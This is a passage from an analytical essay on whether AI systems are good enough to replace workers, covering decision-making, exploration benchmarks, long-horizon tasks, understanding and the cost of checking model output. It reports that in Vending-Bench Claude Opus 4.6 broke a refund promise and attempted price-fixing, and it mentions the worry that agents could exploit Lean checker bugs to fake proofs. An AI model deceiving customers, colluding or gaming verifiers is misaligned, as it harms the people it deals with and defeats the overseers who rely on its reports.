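In this section, a goal is a result that a system keeps steering towards as circumstances change. A system makes a decision if it can take at least two actions, estimates how well each would serve a goal, and acts on those estimates. It would have acted differently if the estimates had been different.

A thermostat has a goal in this thin sense, because it keeps a room near 20 degrees whether the weather is mild or freezing. But it makes no decisions, because it compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off without estimating the result of either action.

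A chess program makes decisions. It searches many possible lines of play, scores the resulting positions and makes the move with the best prospects. Its programmers chose the goal of winning, and the program can't change it.

If a manager tells an employee to book the cheapest flight that arrives before noon, the goal is entirely the manager's, but the employee still makes a decision when she compares the flights. If he tells her which flight to book, she can only decide whether to obey.

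| System | Its goal | Who set the goal | Can it choose another? | Does it decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A room at 20 degrees | The householder | No | No |
| Chess program | To win | The programmers | No | Yes |
| Employee following instructions | A cheap flight before noon | Her manager | Yes, she can refuse or resign | Yes, if she has options |
| LLM fresh from pretraining | None outside the text | Nobody | No | No |
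| Coding agent | A program that passes its tests | The user | Only the steps along the way | Yes, when it compares repairs |

The last row depends on how the agent behaves. For example, an agent may be about to fix a bug by editing a company's payment code when the user says that nobody may touch that file. If the agent then looks for a fix elsewhere, it is choosing actions for their effect on a goal. A written chain of reasoning is weaker evidence of this, because a model can write down one estimate and act on another.

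Sutton's theory doesn't support a stronger objection than his own, which some people make, that a machine's goals are never its own because people gave them to it. He told Patel that the reward in reinforcement learning is arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, for a squirrel it may be getting nuts, and for animals in general it is pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Squirrels don't choose to like nuts, and although people choose many of their goals, such as becoming a doctor, they do so partly because of wants they didn't choose. If intelligence required choosing one's most basic goals, squirrels and probably people wouldn't count as intelligent.

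### Early experiments on exploration

Whether models make good decisions is a separate question. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) say that a decision-making agent must be able to generalise, explore and plan. Exploring means taking an action that may not be the best for now in order to learn something. They studied exploration with bandit problems, like the two-lever machine described earlier.

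A standard program for these problems, called UCB, gives each option a score and picks the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the number of turns so far and n is how often the program has tried that option. After 20 turns, an option with an average reward of 0.6 over 15 tries scores 0.60 + 0.63 = 1.23. One with an average reward of 0.4 over five tries scores 0.40 + 1.09 = 1.49, so the program next tries the second option, whose lower average could easily be bad luck.

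The main test gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons, one of which paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button after a handful of tries in more than 60 per cent of its 500-turn runs. With some other prompts, it pressed all the buttons about equally often, however many results it had seen. The only set-up that worked well used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's average payout, which outside software calculated.

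Schmied and colleagues looked for the cause in Google's Gemma 2 models. With ten options and 50 turns, the two larger models tried only 65 per cent of the options on average, and they mostly stopped trying new ones after about ten turns. The researchers also told the largest model to write out the UCB program, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the best option 87 per cent of the time. When it did, it picked that option only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it picked the best of the options it had already tried. By the definition above, Gemma often wasn't deciding based on the estimates it had just written down.

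After 30,000 updates of training with rewards, the share of options that the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for trying anything new raised the share from 50 to 70 per cent. Sutton similarly wants part of his own agents' reward to depend on how much their understanding of their surroundings improves. When the researchers made the largest Gemma model try every option once at the start, it almost matched UCB, so its main weakness was in gathering information.

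However, training has to reward exploration. According to *Look Before You Leap* (2026), training Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with rewards for completing tasks reduced the share of its surroundings that it explored from 28.5 to 18.8 per cent. A model can learn to finish familiar tasks quickly while becoming less likely to explore.

### What newer models do

Gemma 2 and GPT-4 are old models, but several studies from 2026 found related weaknesses in newer ones. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models search problems with traps. In one, the model searches a tree of hidden rewards, where some branches start well but stop improving, while others start badly but end much better. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58 per cent of the best possible reward, while a simple search program reached 94 per cent. GPT-5 ran without its reasoning mode, but reasoning did not reliably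 improve results. On a different problem, it lowered GPT-5 mini's result from 85 to 61 per cent.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested how well people and models gather evidence and, separately, how well they draw conclusions from it. They used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90 per cent of the time while the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 turns and then says which is the odd one out. Forty-six people played 100 games each and were right about 61 per cent of the time. The best models did about as well, and an ideal player would be right 67.8 per cent of the time. Several models matched or beat people at drawing a conclusion from the evidence they had collected, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

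The names of the options can also lead a model to choose badly. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested this in *Semantic Bandits* by measuring regret, which is 0 for a player that always picks the best option and 1 for one that always picks the worst. With meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15, the same as the UCB algorithm. In a task about recommending clothes, names that wrongly suggested which items were best raised its regret to 0.56, even though each item always gave the same reward and trying each one once would have revealed the best. A person might also start with the item that sounded best, and helpful names reduced the model's regret to 0.07. The model's mistake was to keep relying on the names once results were available.

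*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on choosing chemistry and biology experiments. The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of cases, but the experiments they picked were mostly close to ones already in the context window. A stronger stated intention to explore did little or nothing to make the picks more novel. When the researchers removed the history of earlier experiments, exploration recovered. They conclude that the models intend to explore but are bad at it. The models beat the best statistical program on two of the seven datasets, but none beat it on average.

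The most recent of these tests, *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), included GPT-6.1 Sol. It simulated a laboratory looking for a good protein among 160,000 candidates, with only 60 measurements allowed. Each measurement contains random error, so a high reading may be luck, and the agent has to choose between testing a new candidate and repeating a promising test. The study used one artificial set of candidates and data on two real proteins, GB1 and PhoQ. In the table, the best candidate in each set would score 8.76. The guessing rule is a short program that tries small changes to its best candidate so far.

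| | Repeat tests, artificial set | Final pick, artificial set | Final pick, GB1 | Final pick, PhoQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.12 | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 | 1.72 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 | 2.05 |

On the artificial set, every model did slightly worse than the guessing rule. The rule had an advantage there because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeat tests after seeing which number worked best. Sol did better than the rule on both real proteins, but its lead is uncertain on GB1 and very small on PhoQ.

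The models also failed in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 and two others kept repeating tests, apparently because they ran out of new candidates worth trying, and they repeated fewer tests when given a list of untried ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few tests and often chose its winner based on a single lucky reading. So the newer models don't share a common fault caused by learning from imitation.

Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person on ARC-AGI-3, which makes it harder to claim that LLMs can't explore. But the games have no random rewards, so a single try shows what an action does in a given situation. Astra also had its earlier reasoning available, while Karim and Keon's agents had only a record of their orders and readings, and no tools. An agent that could run code could use UCB. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites earlier work in which building a standard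 exploration method into an LLM was much more effective than relying on a prompt.

None of these studies supports premise 3. A model that stops exploring too early is still making decisions, though bad ones, like a gambler who keeps pulling the wrong lever. The studies do give employers a reason to check how an agent gathers information before trusting it with expensive choices.

### Running a business for a year

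A job also requires decisions that fit together over months. Patel gave Sutton the example of a start-up, which may take ten years to pay off. Sutton's solution is a value function, a learned estimate of how well things are going. If capturing a piece raises a chess program's estimated chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, that gain rewards the move at once, before the game ends. Signing a first customer could likewise reward a founder's earlier decisions.

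Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs released in February 2025, tests a small version of this. An agent begins with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run involves thousands of actions, and forgetting one order can leave the machine empty weeks later.

In the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, against $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied enormously. In one run it mistakenly believed a delivery had arrived, then decided the business had closed, and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't generally happen when the context window filled up, so Andon Labs doubted lack of memory was the cause.

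The second version, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and scores each model by its final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Companies have released much stronger models since February, so those scores are weak evidence of how the newest ones would do.

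Opus 4.6's methods are as relevant to premise 3 as its score. Andon Labs told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it, and it tried to fix prices with competing machines. Andon Labs hadn't suggested either method. Opus 4.6 found them by choosing its actions for their effect on the balance, which is what Sutton says a goal should make possible.

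### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun has argued that long tasks defeat LLMs for a mathematical reason. Each token that an LLM generates has some chance, e, of taking it off the path to a correct answer. If it can never get back, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If errors are independent, an agent's chance of completing a task without error falls exponentially as the number of steps grows. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, an agent would complete 100 steps without error 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps almost never.

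The argument's weak point is its assumption that the system can never recover from an error. If an agent makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but catches and repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and a 100-step task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Patel told Sutton that models recover on a smaller scale when they work on a mathematics problem, write that their approach is wrong and start again. Coding agents can recover more easily because failed tests reveal many of their errors.

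Repair only postpones the problem, because at that rate of repair, 1,000 steps again succeed only 37 per cent of the time. But the formula applies to people as well as LLMs. A bookkeeper who made a mistake that was never corrected in one entry out of a hundred would also produce very few correct ledgers, which is why firms check the books. The length of task a system can manage depends on how often it makes errors and how many of them it catches, and developers can improve both.

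### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has measured how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to complete it, and its tasks are mostly in software. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five.

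If agents failed at a constant rate, λ, for every minute of task length, the chance of success on a task of t minutes would be

e^(−λt)

The success rate would fall to 80 per cent at t = 0.223/λ and to 50 per cent at t = 0.693/λ. The 80 per cent horizon would therefore be about 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon for any model.

METR measured an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of about 0.09. If errors compounded at a constant rate, a model with the same 80 per cent horizon would have a 50 per cent horizon of only 84 minutes, so Opus 4.5 did far better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. The exact ratio is uncertain, because METR's margin of error for the 50 per cent horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

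One explanation is that the model repairs many of its errors. Another is that it can do some kinds of task at almost any length and fails at others even when they are short. Its average success would then fall slowly as tasks get longer, even if it repaired no errors. METR's two figures don't show which explanation is right, but both explanations conflict with the simple version of LeCun's argument. However, a ratio of 0.09 also means that the model fails one time in five on tasks much shorter than its headline figure.

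In May 2026 METR put the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. In June it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and cautioned that they were not robust. These measurements are too uncertain to show whether success drops sharply on tasks that take people weeks. To find out, METR would need many more tasks of that length, and skilled people would have to spend weeks on each to establish how long it takes.

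## Understanding and models of the world

The good-enough view's second premise, that work requires only as much understanding as the task demands, is almost a tautology as stated. People disagree about how much understanding ordinary jobs demand, and they often mean different things by "understanding."

Suppose a cook understands that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Conscious grasp means the idea makes sense to her when she thinks about it. Grounded meaning connects her words to things outside language, so "boil" refers to what she has seen in pans and felt on her fingers. A causal model is a compact account of why it happens, in this case that thinner air presses less on the water. It lets her work out that a sealed pot, which raises the pressure, will cook faster, even if nobody has told her. Reliable competence means only that her potatoes come out properly cooked at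 3,000 metres, however she manages it.

If good-enough performance is the standard for general intelligence, an AI system does not strictly need a causal model of the world. But such a model may still matter, because it may be what keeps the system from failing in situations it has never encountered.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that machines don't understand. He imagines himself in a locked room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to pass back, and the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a program deals only with the shapes of symbols.

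Many critics answer that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say this assumes what he needs to prove, since a man could be running a second mind without access to what it knows.

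Others suggest putting the computer in a robot, so that cameras and arms connect its symbols to the world. Searle says the cameras would only send him more symbols. A third reply supposes that the rules simulate the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If following those rules produces no understanding, it is hard to say how the neurons produce any. Searle answers that simulating a brain doesn't create a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

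Philosophers still disagree about these replies to Searle's Chinese room argument. The argument is about conscious understanding and grounded meaning, not competence, since Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. An employer who needs only competent work, such as answering letters in Chinese, can therefore ignore the dispute.

### The octopus

In a 2020 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used an imaginary octopus to represent a language model. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes expert at predicting which words follow which, though it has never seen anything on land. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place, but it eventually fails to pass as the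 other islander.

In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts answering one of them in the other's place. It handles small talk well, and when she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get away with praising the idea. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to convey, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that nobody can learn this relation from the expressions alone.

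Bender and Koller's argument is about grounded meaning, but unlike Searle's, it also predicts that models without grounding will perform poorly. That prediction has held up badly. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help with a bear attack, its replies were useless, but current chatbots give sensible advice. One reason is that the octopus in their thought experiment could learn only from two people's conversations, whereas an LLM trains on trillions of tokens of text, including a good deal about bears. A defender of the argument can reply that the models have merely read the answer and would still fail in a truly unfamiliar emergency.

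Text also contains more of the world's structure than the story suggests. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places. They found that a simple linear formula could recover each place's approximate latitude and longitude from the network's internal activity, though the models had not been trained on maps. This is knowledge about Lisbon's position, not only about the word, though it is less than knowing what it is like to stand there.

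Bender and Koller said their argument didn't apply to a system that learns from something besides text. Many current models also train on images, and coding agents train on what happens when their programs run, which connects the word "crash" to actual crashes.

### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that skill can exist without understanding, which he called "competence without comprehension". He thought people have the relation backwards when they assume that a worker has to understand a job to do it well. Termites build mounds with elaborate ventilation, though no termite has a plan of the mound. Human operators once ran lifts by following rules about when to stop and how many people to let in. Engineers built those rules into the machinery, and the lifts then ran without anybody in charge who understood them.

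Dennett thought that comprehension was real, but that it came in degrees and consisted of many smaller competences. If he was right, asking whether an LLM really understands is less useful than asking what it can do and where it fails.

Competence of this kind can break down when circumstances change. In a story Dennett liked, a digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again, sometimes dozens of times. Later observers found that real wasps vary more than the story suggests, but it still illustrates a routine that works only if nobody interferes.

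Training gives a reason to expect something similar in neural networks. Suppose a model trains on recipes that all come from kitchens near sea level. The rule "boil potatoes for 20 minutes" and a full theory of air pressure predict those recipes equally well, so learning the theory would not reduce the model's error. Training will probably produce only a shallow understanding, and the model will be wrong about cooking on a mountain. If the developer adds high-altitude recipes from Bolivia, the shallow rule will increase the training error.

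A network can also find a deeper rule when memorising is expensive. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied this in 2023 with a small transformer that learned addition on a clock face of 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. At first it memorised those and got nearly all the others wrong. But the training method also penalised large weights, and after thousands more steps the network got almost every sum right. Nanda and colleagues worked out how. The network had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add angles with the school identity

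cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The network learned a compact rule that carries over to new cases, because the rule needed smaller weights than a long list of answers would. Whether a large model learns such a rule for a particular subject depends on how varied the training material is and whether a simpler trick would work.

### Boards, streets and orbits

Researchers have looked inside networks to find out what they have learned. In an early experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01 per cent. It did nearly as well when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so it can't have been repeating memorised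 games.

Li and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of the squares. Because a probe might compute the board itself instead of reading it from Othello-GPT, they also changed the activity until the probe's output showed that a disc had flipped. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were mostly legal on the altered board, which showed that it had built a model of the board from text alone and was using it to predict moves.

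In 2024, however, interpretability researchers found that Othello-GPT seems to compute the state of the board using many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than a general rule for flipping discs.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a clearer failure that year in a model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The model produced valid routes nearly every time, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its answers had streets that don't exist, some of them running over others. When they closed 1 per cent of the streets and forced detours, its success rate fell to 67 per cent, whereas a taxi driver with a rough but genuine mental map would have little trouble with so few closures.

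Their next study, in 2025, was about gravitation. They trained a transformer on millions of simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Then they gave it a little further training to predict the force on each planet. A model that had discovered Newton's law,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

should have found this easy, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. The transformer's forces were badly wrong. When the researchers fitted a formula to them, they got a meaningless expression, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. They also gave leading LLMs of the time some of the force measurements, and those models didn't recover the law either, though all of them could recite it.

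Astronomers used Kepler's ellipses to predict orbits well before Newton. Newton's law was a better kind of knowledge because it also covered tides, comets and falling apples. The transformer learned something closer to Kepler's ellipses, which was enough for the predictions it was trained to make. In the same study, Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on Othello tend to confuse two boards when the same next moves are legal on both. This is also what we would expect if models learn only what is necessary for their predictions.

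These small networks were trained on one kind of data, and a large model trained on many subjects is more likely to learn what those subjects have in common. But the experiments directly address causal models, and they are evidence against inferring that a network has a causal model because it predicts well. The Manhattan result is the most worrying for an employer, because a test on ordinary routes would have missed the fault.

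### Explaining a concept and using it

Vafa also co-wrote *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper led by Marina Mancoridis on how models can explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. Asked about the ABAB rhyme scheme, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme. It then filled the gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

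One study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to write an example of it or edit a text into one. They were better at recognising examples, though well short of perfect.

A short exam can test whether a person understands a concept because people tend to misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. For example, someone who can define a sonnet can usually recognise one. If a model's mistakes follow a different pattern, the same exam is much weaker evidence of what the model understands. This is a serious problem for judging models by human tests, including the breadth tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

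The results show that being able to explain a concept doesn't guarantee being able to apply it. They don't show that the models had no grasp of the concept, since many students can define a confidence interval and still misuse one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 40 per cent figure is out of date. An employer should test a newer model on the work itself rather than on questions about it.

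### Learning about the world from text

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, argue that the trouble starts with training to predict the next token. A world model instead learns how a situation changes when somebody acts:

next state = f(present state, action)

Seeing that two things occur together doesn't show that one causes the other. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. Text mostly records what people saw. Critics who make this argument add that many different situations can produce the same description, so more text may not be enough to settle which situation is real. They accept that LLMs represent some facts about the world internally, but say that nothing in next-token training forces these representations to be consistent.

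In one test, researchers invented a strategy game, FLUX, with rules in plain English. Reinforcement-learning agents trained in a simulator built from those rules won about 79 per cent of their games, while LLMs playing from the text won 11 per cent and sometimes made illegal moves or lost track of the position.

The comparison favoured the winning agents, which had practised FLUX and had an exact model of the game from the researchers. An LLM agent with a programming tool could write a simulator of the game from its rules, much as GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to plan its moves in ARC-AGI-3. The FLUX results are therefore good evidence that an explicit model of a game helps a player, but they do little to show that an LLM can't acquire one.

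Yann LeCun, whose company, AMI Labs, works on world models, makes a related argument based on data volume. According to the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, he estimates that a typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to about 100. By this estimate, a small child has taken in as much data as a leading model, nearly all of it about the physical world.

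Bytes don't measure useful information. By this count, a child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, about as much as the text of 14,000 novels, even though each moment of vision is nearly the same as the one before. LeCun has replied that repetition is helpful because a learner can find structure only in data that is partly predictable. That may be so, but it gives no reason to think that a byte of vision and a byte of text are equally useful. Children blind from birth miss most of the 100 terabytes, yet they grow up understanding space, objects and causes.

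His conclusion is more plausible without the arithmetic. Everyone knows some things that hardly anyone writes down, such as how a wet towel hangs or how hard to grip an egg. A model trained only on text will have gaps in its causal model of such things and in its competence with them, which is a reason to train on video and robot data as well. These gaps may not matter much for a job that consists of reading and writing documents.

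### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

If LLMs lack understanding, they should be unable to solve famous unsolved problems in mathematics, of which the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March 2026 that people prize such problems because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

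Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood cases, the hypothesis is that every s for which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros control how far the prime numbers stray from their expected frequency. The standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion is off by about 38,000 out of 37.6 billion. If the hypothesis is true, then for larger numbers x the error never grows much faster than √x.

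On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

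Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps, though its contribution sounds small. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was publishing before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics. He took his account of Claude's parts from a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense".

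Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks.

1. The statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it the year before, so nobody wrote an easier version to suit this proof.
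2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official checker and several others, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

A bug in a checker was a reasonable worry. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that powerful AI models had found many bugs in Lean's checkers that year, and that some people wondered if an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent try this unprompted. His new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof of its own reliability, was among those that accepted Alpöge's file. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard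 axioms (unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026)). The verified theorems also include a generalised version for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not the most general versions that mathematicians would like to prove.

The theorem is about as certain as mathematics gets, but almost everything else about it is still unreviewed. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that as of December no journal had published a readable version, and that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said no human yet fully understood the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a draft explanation. The length of the argument in ordinary language is also uncertain. Several outlets gave it as 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later apologised for what IBTimes Australia calls a joke about that figure.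 The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. Mathematicians are also still reading a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI.

The account of who did what is the weakest part of the evidence, because Lean can't check it and it comes only from Alpöge, whose employer went public that same week. He clearly chose the approach, and nobody knows how far Claude would have got without him.

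Even so, the proof is very strong evidence of competence in a field where competence seemed to need deep understanding. It is hard to see how a shallow trick could have kept such a vast number of steps consistent and solved a problem that had defeated people for 167 years. Claude must have had some workable model of the mathematics, though that model may not be compact, since the proof runs to 17 million lines. A good test will be whether the proof's ideas carry over to the L-functions it leaves out. Understanding AI says that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to judge its ideas yet.

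The octopus argument has little force here, because a mathematical proof depends on nothing outside its own definitions. For the same reason, the proof is limited evidence of how well a model would do other work. Mathematics gives a model perfect feedback, because a checker can mark every attempt. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that such models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

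The Lean checker is the closest real-life equivalent to Searle's Chinese room, in which symbols are processed without conscious understanding. It follows rules about symbols, and nobody thinks it understands number theory. TechSpot points out that the software only has to confirm that each step follows, not judge whether the reasoning is persuasive. It completed in a day checks that would have taken expert referees months or years.

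The amount of understanding the task demanded depends on what the result is for. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of published results assume the hypothesis. Those results now hold whether or not anyone can follow the proof. But most mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true, and for them the work is unfinished. Maynard was "super excited" that the problem was solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had done it.

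### Learning to drive

Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since no car had yet reached level 5 self-driving, even though companies have billions of hours of training data and most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours (NDTV (2026)).

Level 5, the top of the car industry's scale, means a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. LeCun is right that nobody sells one. But level 4, driving without a human in a limited area, has existed for years. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human driving in the same places and found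 far fewer crashes that caused injuries. The cars rely on detailed maps and expensive sensors, and remote staff can advise them when they get stuck.

LeCun's example is weaker than it sounds as a claim about what machines can do. One user who replied to him pointed out that driverless cars were already carrying customers. Those cars can serve a passenger in central Phoenix even though they couldn't cross the Andes.

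LeCun's point about learning is better. A 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and no driverless car has learned from anything close to that. Another user objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is fair, since before her first lesson she can already judge distances and guess what a child with a ball will do next. But it supports LeCun's view that machines lack a general model of the physical world. She already has one, and driving is a small addition to it. His comparison does slightly overstate her skill, since American teenagers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile driven as drivers over 20.

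Self-driving taxis drive reliably within their area. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours is less competent at first, but she has a causal model that she can use in a new country. A taxi company can manage without a car that learns this quickly, because once it has trained one driver it can copy the software into every car it owns. But since the software lacks such a model, the company has to spend months mapping and testing each time it expands before it can carry passengers.

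## Good enough for the task and cheaper than a person

A taxi company can afford months of mapping if fares eventually cover the cost. The third premise of the good-enough view extends this reasoning to all work, holding that a system that does a job adequately for less than a person costs will replace the person. Testing this premise requires comparing a wage with the model's price plus the cost of having somebody check its work and redo the failures. With those costs included, even a model priced at a dollar can be more expensive than a person.

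### When it pays to try the machine first

Suppose a company lets a model attempt each job, has an employee check the result, and gives the job to a person if the result is no good. An attempt costs a, a check costs v, the model succeeds with probability p, and a person costs H. The company pays for the attempt and the check every time, but for the person only when the model fails. The average cost of a job is therefore

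a + v + (1 − p)H

This is less than H, the cost of using a person from the start, if

a + v < pH

The left side is the cost of trying, and the right side is the human labour that trying saves on average.

For example, suppose a person charges 400 to write a report, while an attempt by the model costs 10 and checking it costs 60. If the model succeeds half the time and a person writes the report when it fails, the average cost is 10 + 60 + 0.5 × 400 = 270. The company saves an average of 130 per report, and it would save money at any success rate above 17.5 per cent.

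In that calculation, the checker catches every failure. Suppose instead that he misses one in ten, and that each missed failure costs the company 5,000, perhaps because a client acts on a wrong figure. The table shows the costs for 100 reports.

| | Checker catches everything | Checker misses one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 checks | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Reports that a person redoes | 20,000 | 18,000 |
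| Failures that nobody catches | 0 | 25,000 |
| **Average per report** | **270** | **500** |

The person, at 400, is now cheaper. A lower price for the model would hardly help, since the average cost would still be 490 if its attempts were free. To be cheaper than the person, the model would have to succeed about 62 per cent of the time, or the checker would have to miss fewer than about 6 per cent of the model's failures.

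If the person's reports also contained an equally costly error more than about 3.6 per cent of the time, the company would again do better to try the model first. If a bad result cost only 100, the company could skip the check and pay an average of 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60. Premise 3 can therefore be true of one job and false of another, even if the model is equally cheap and equally good at both, because jobs differ in how much it costs to check the work and in what happens when an error is missed.

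### Single tasks

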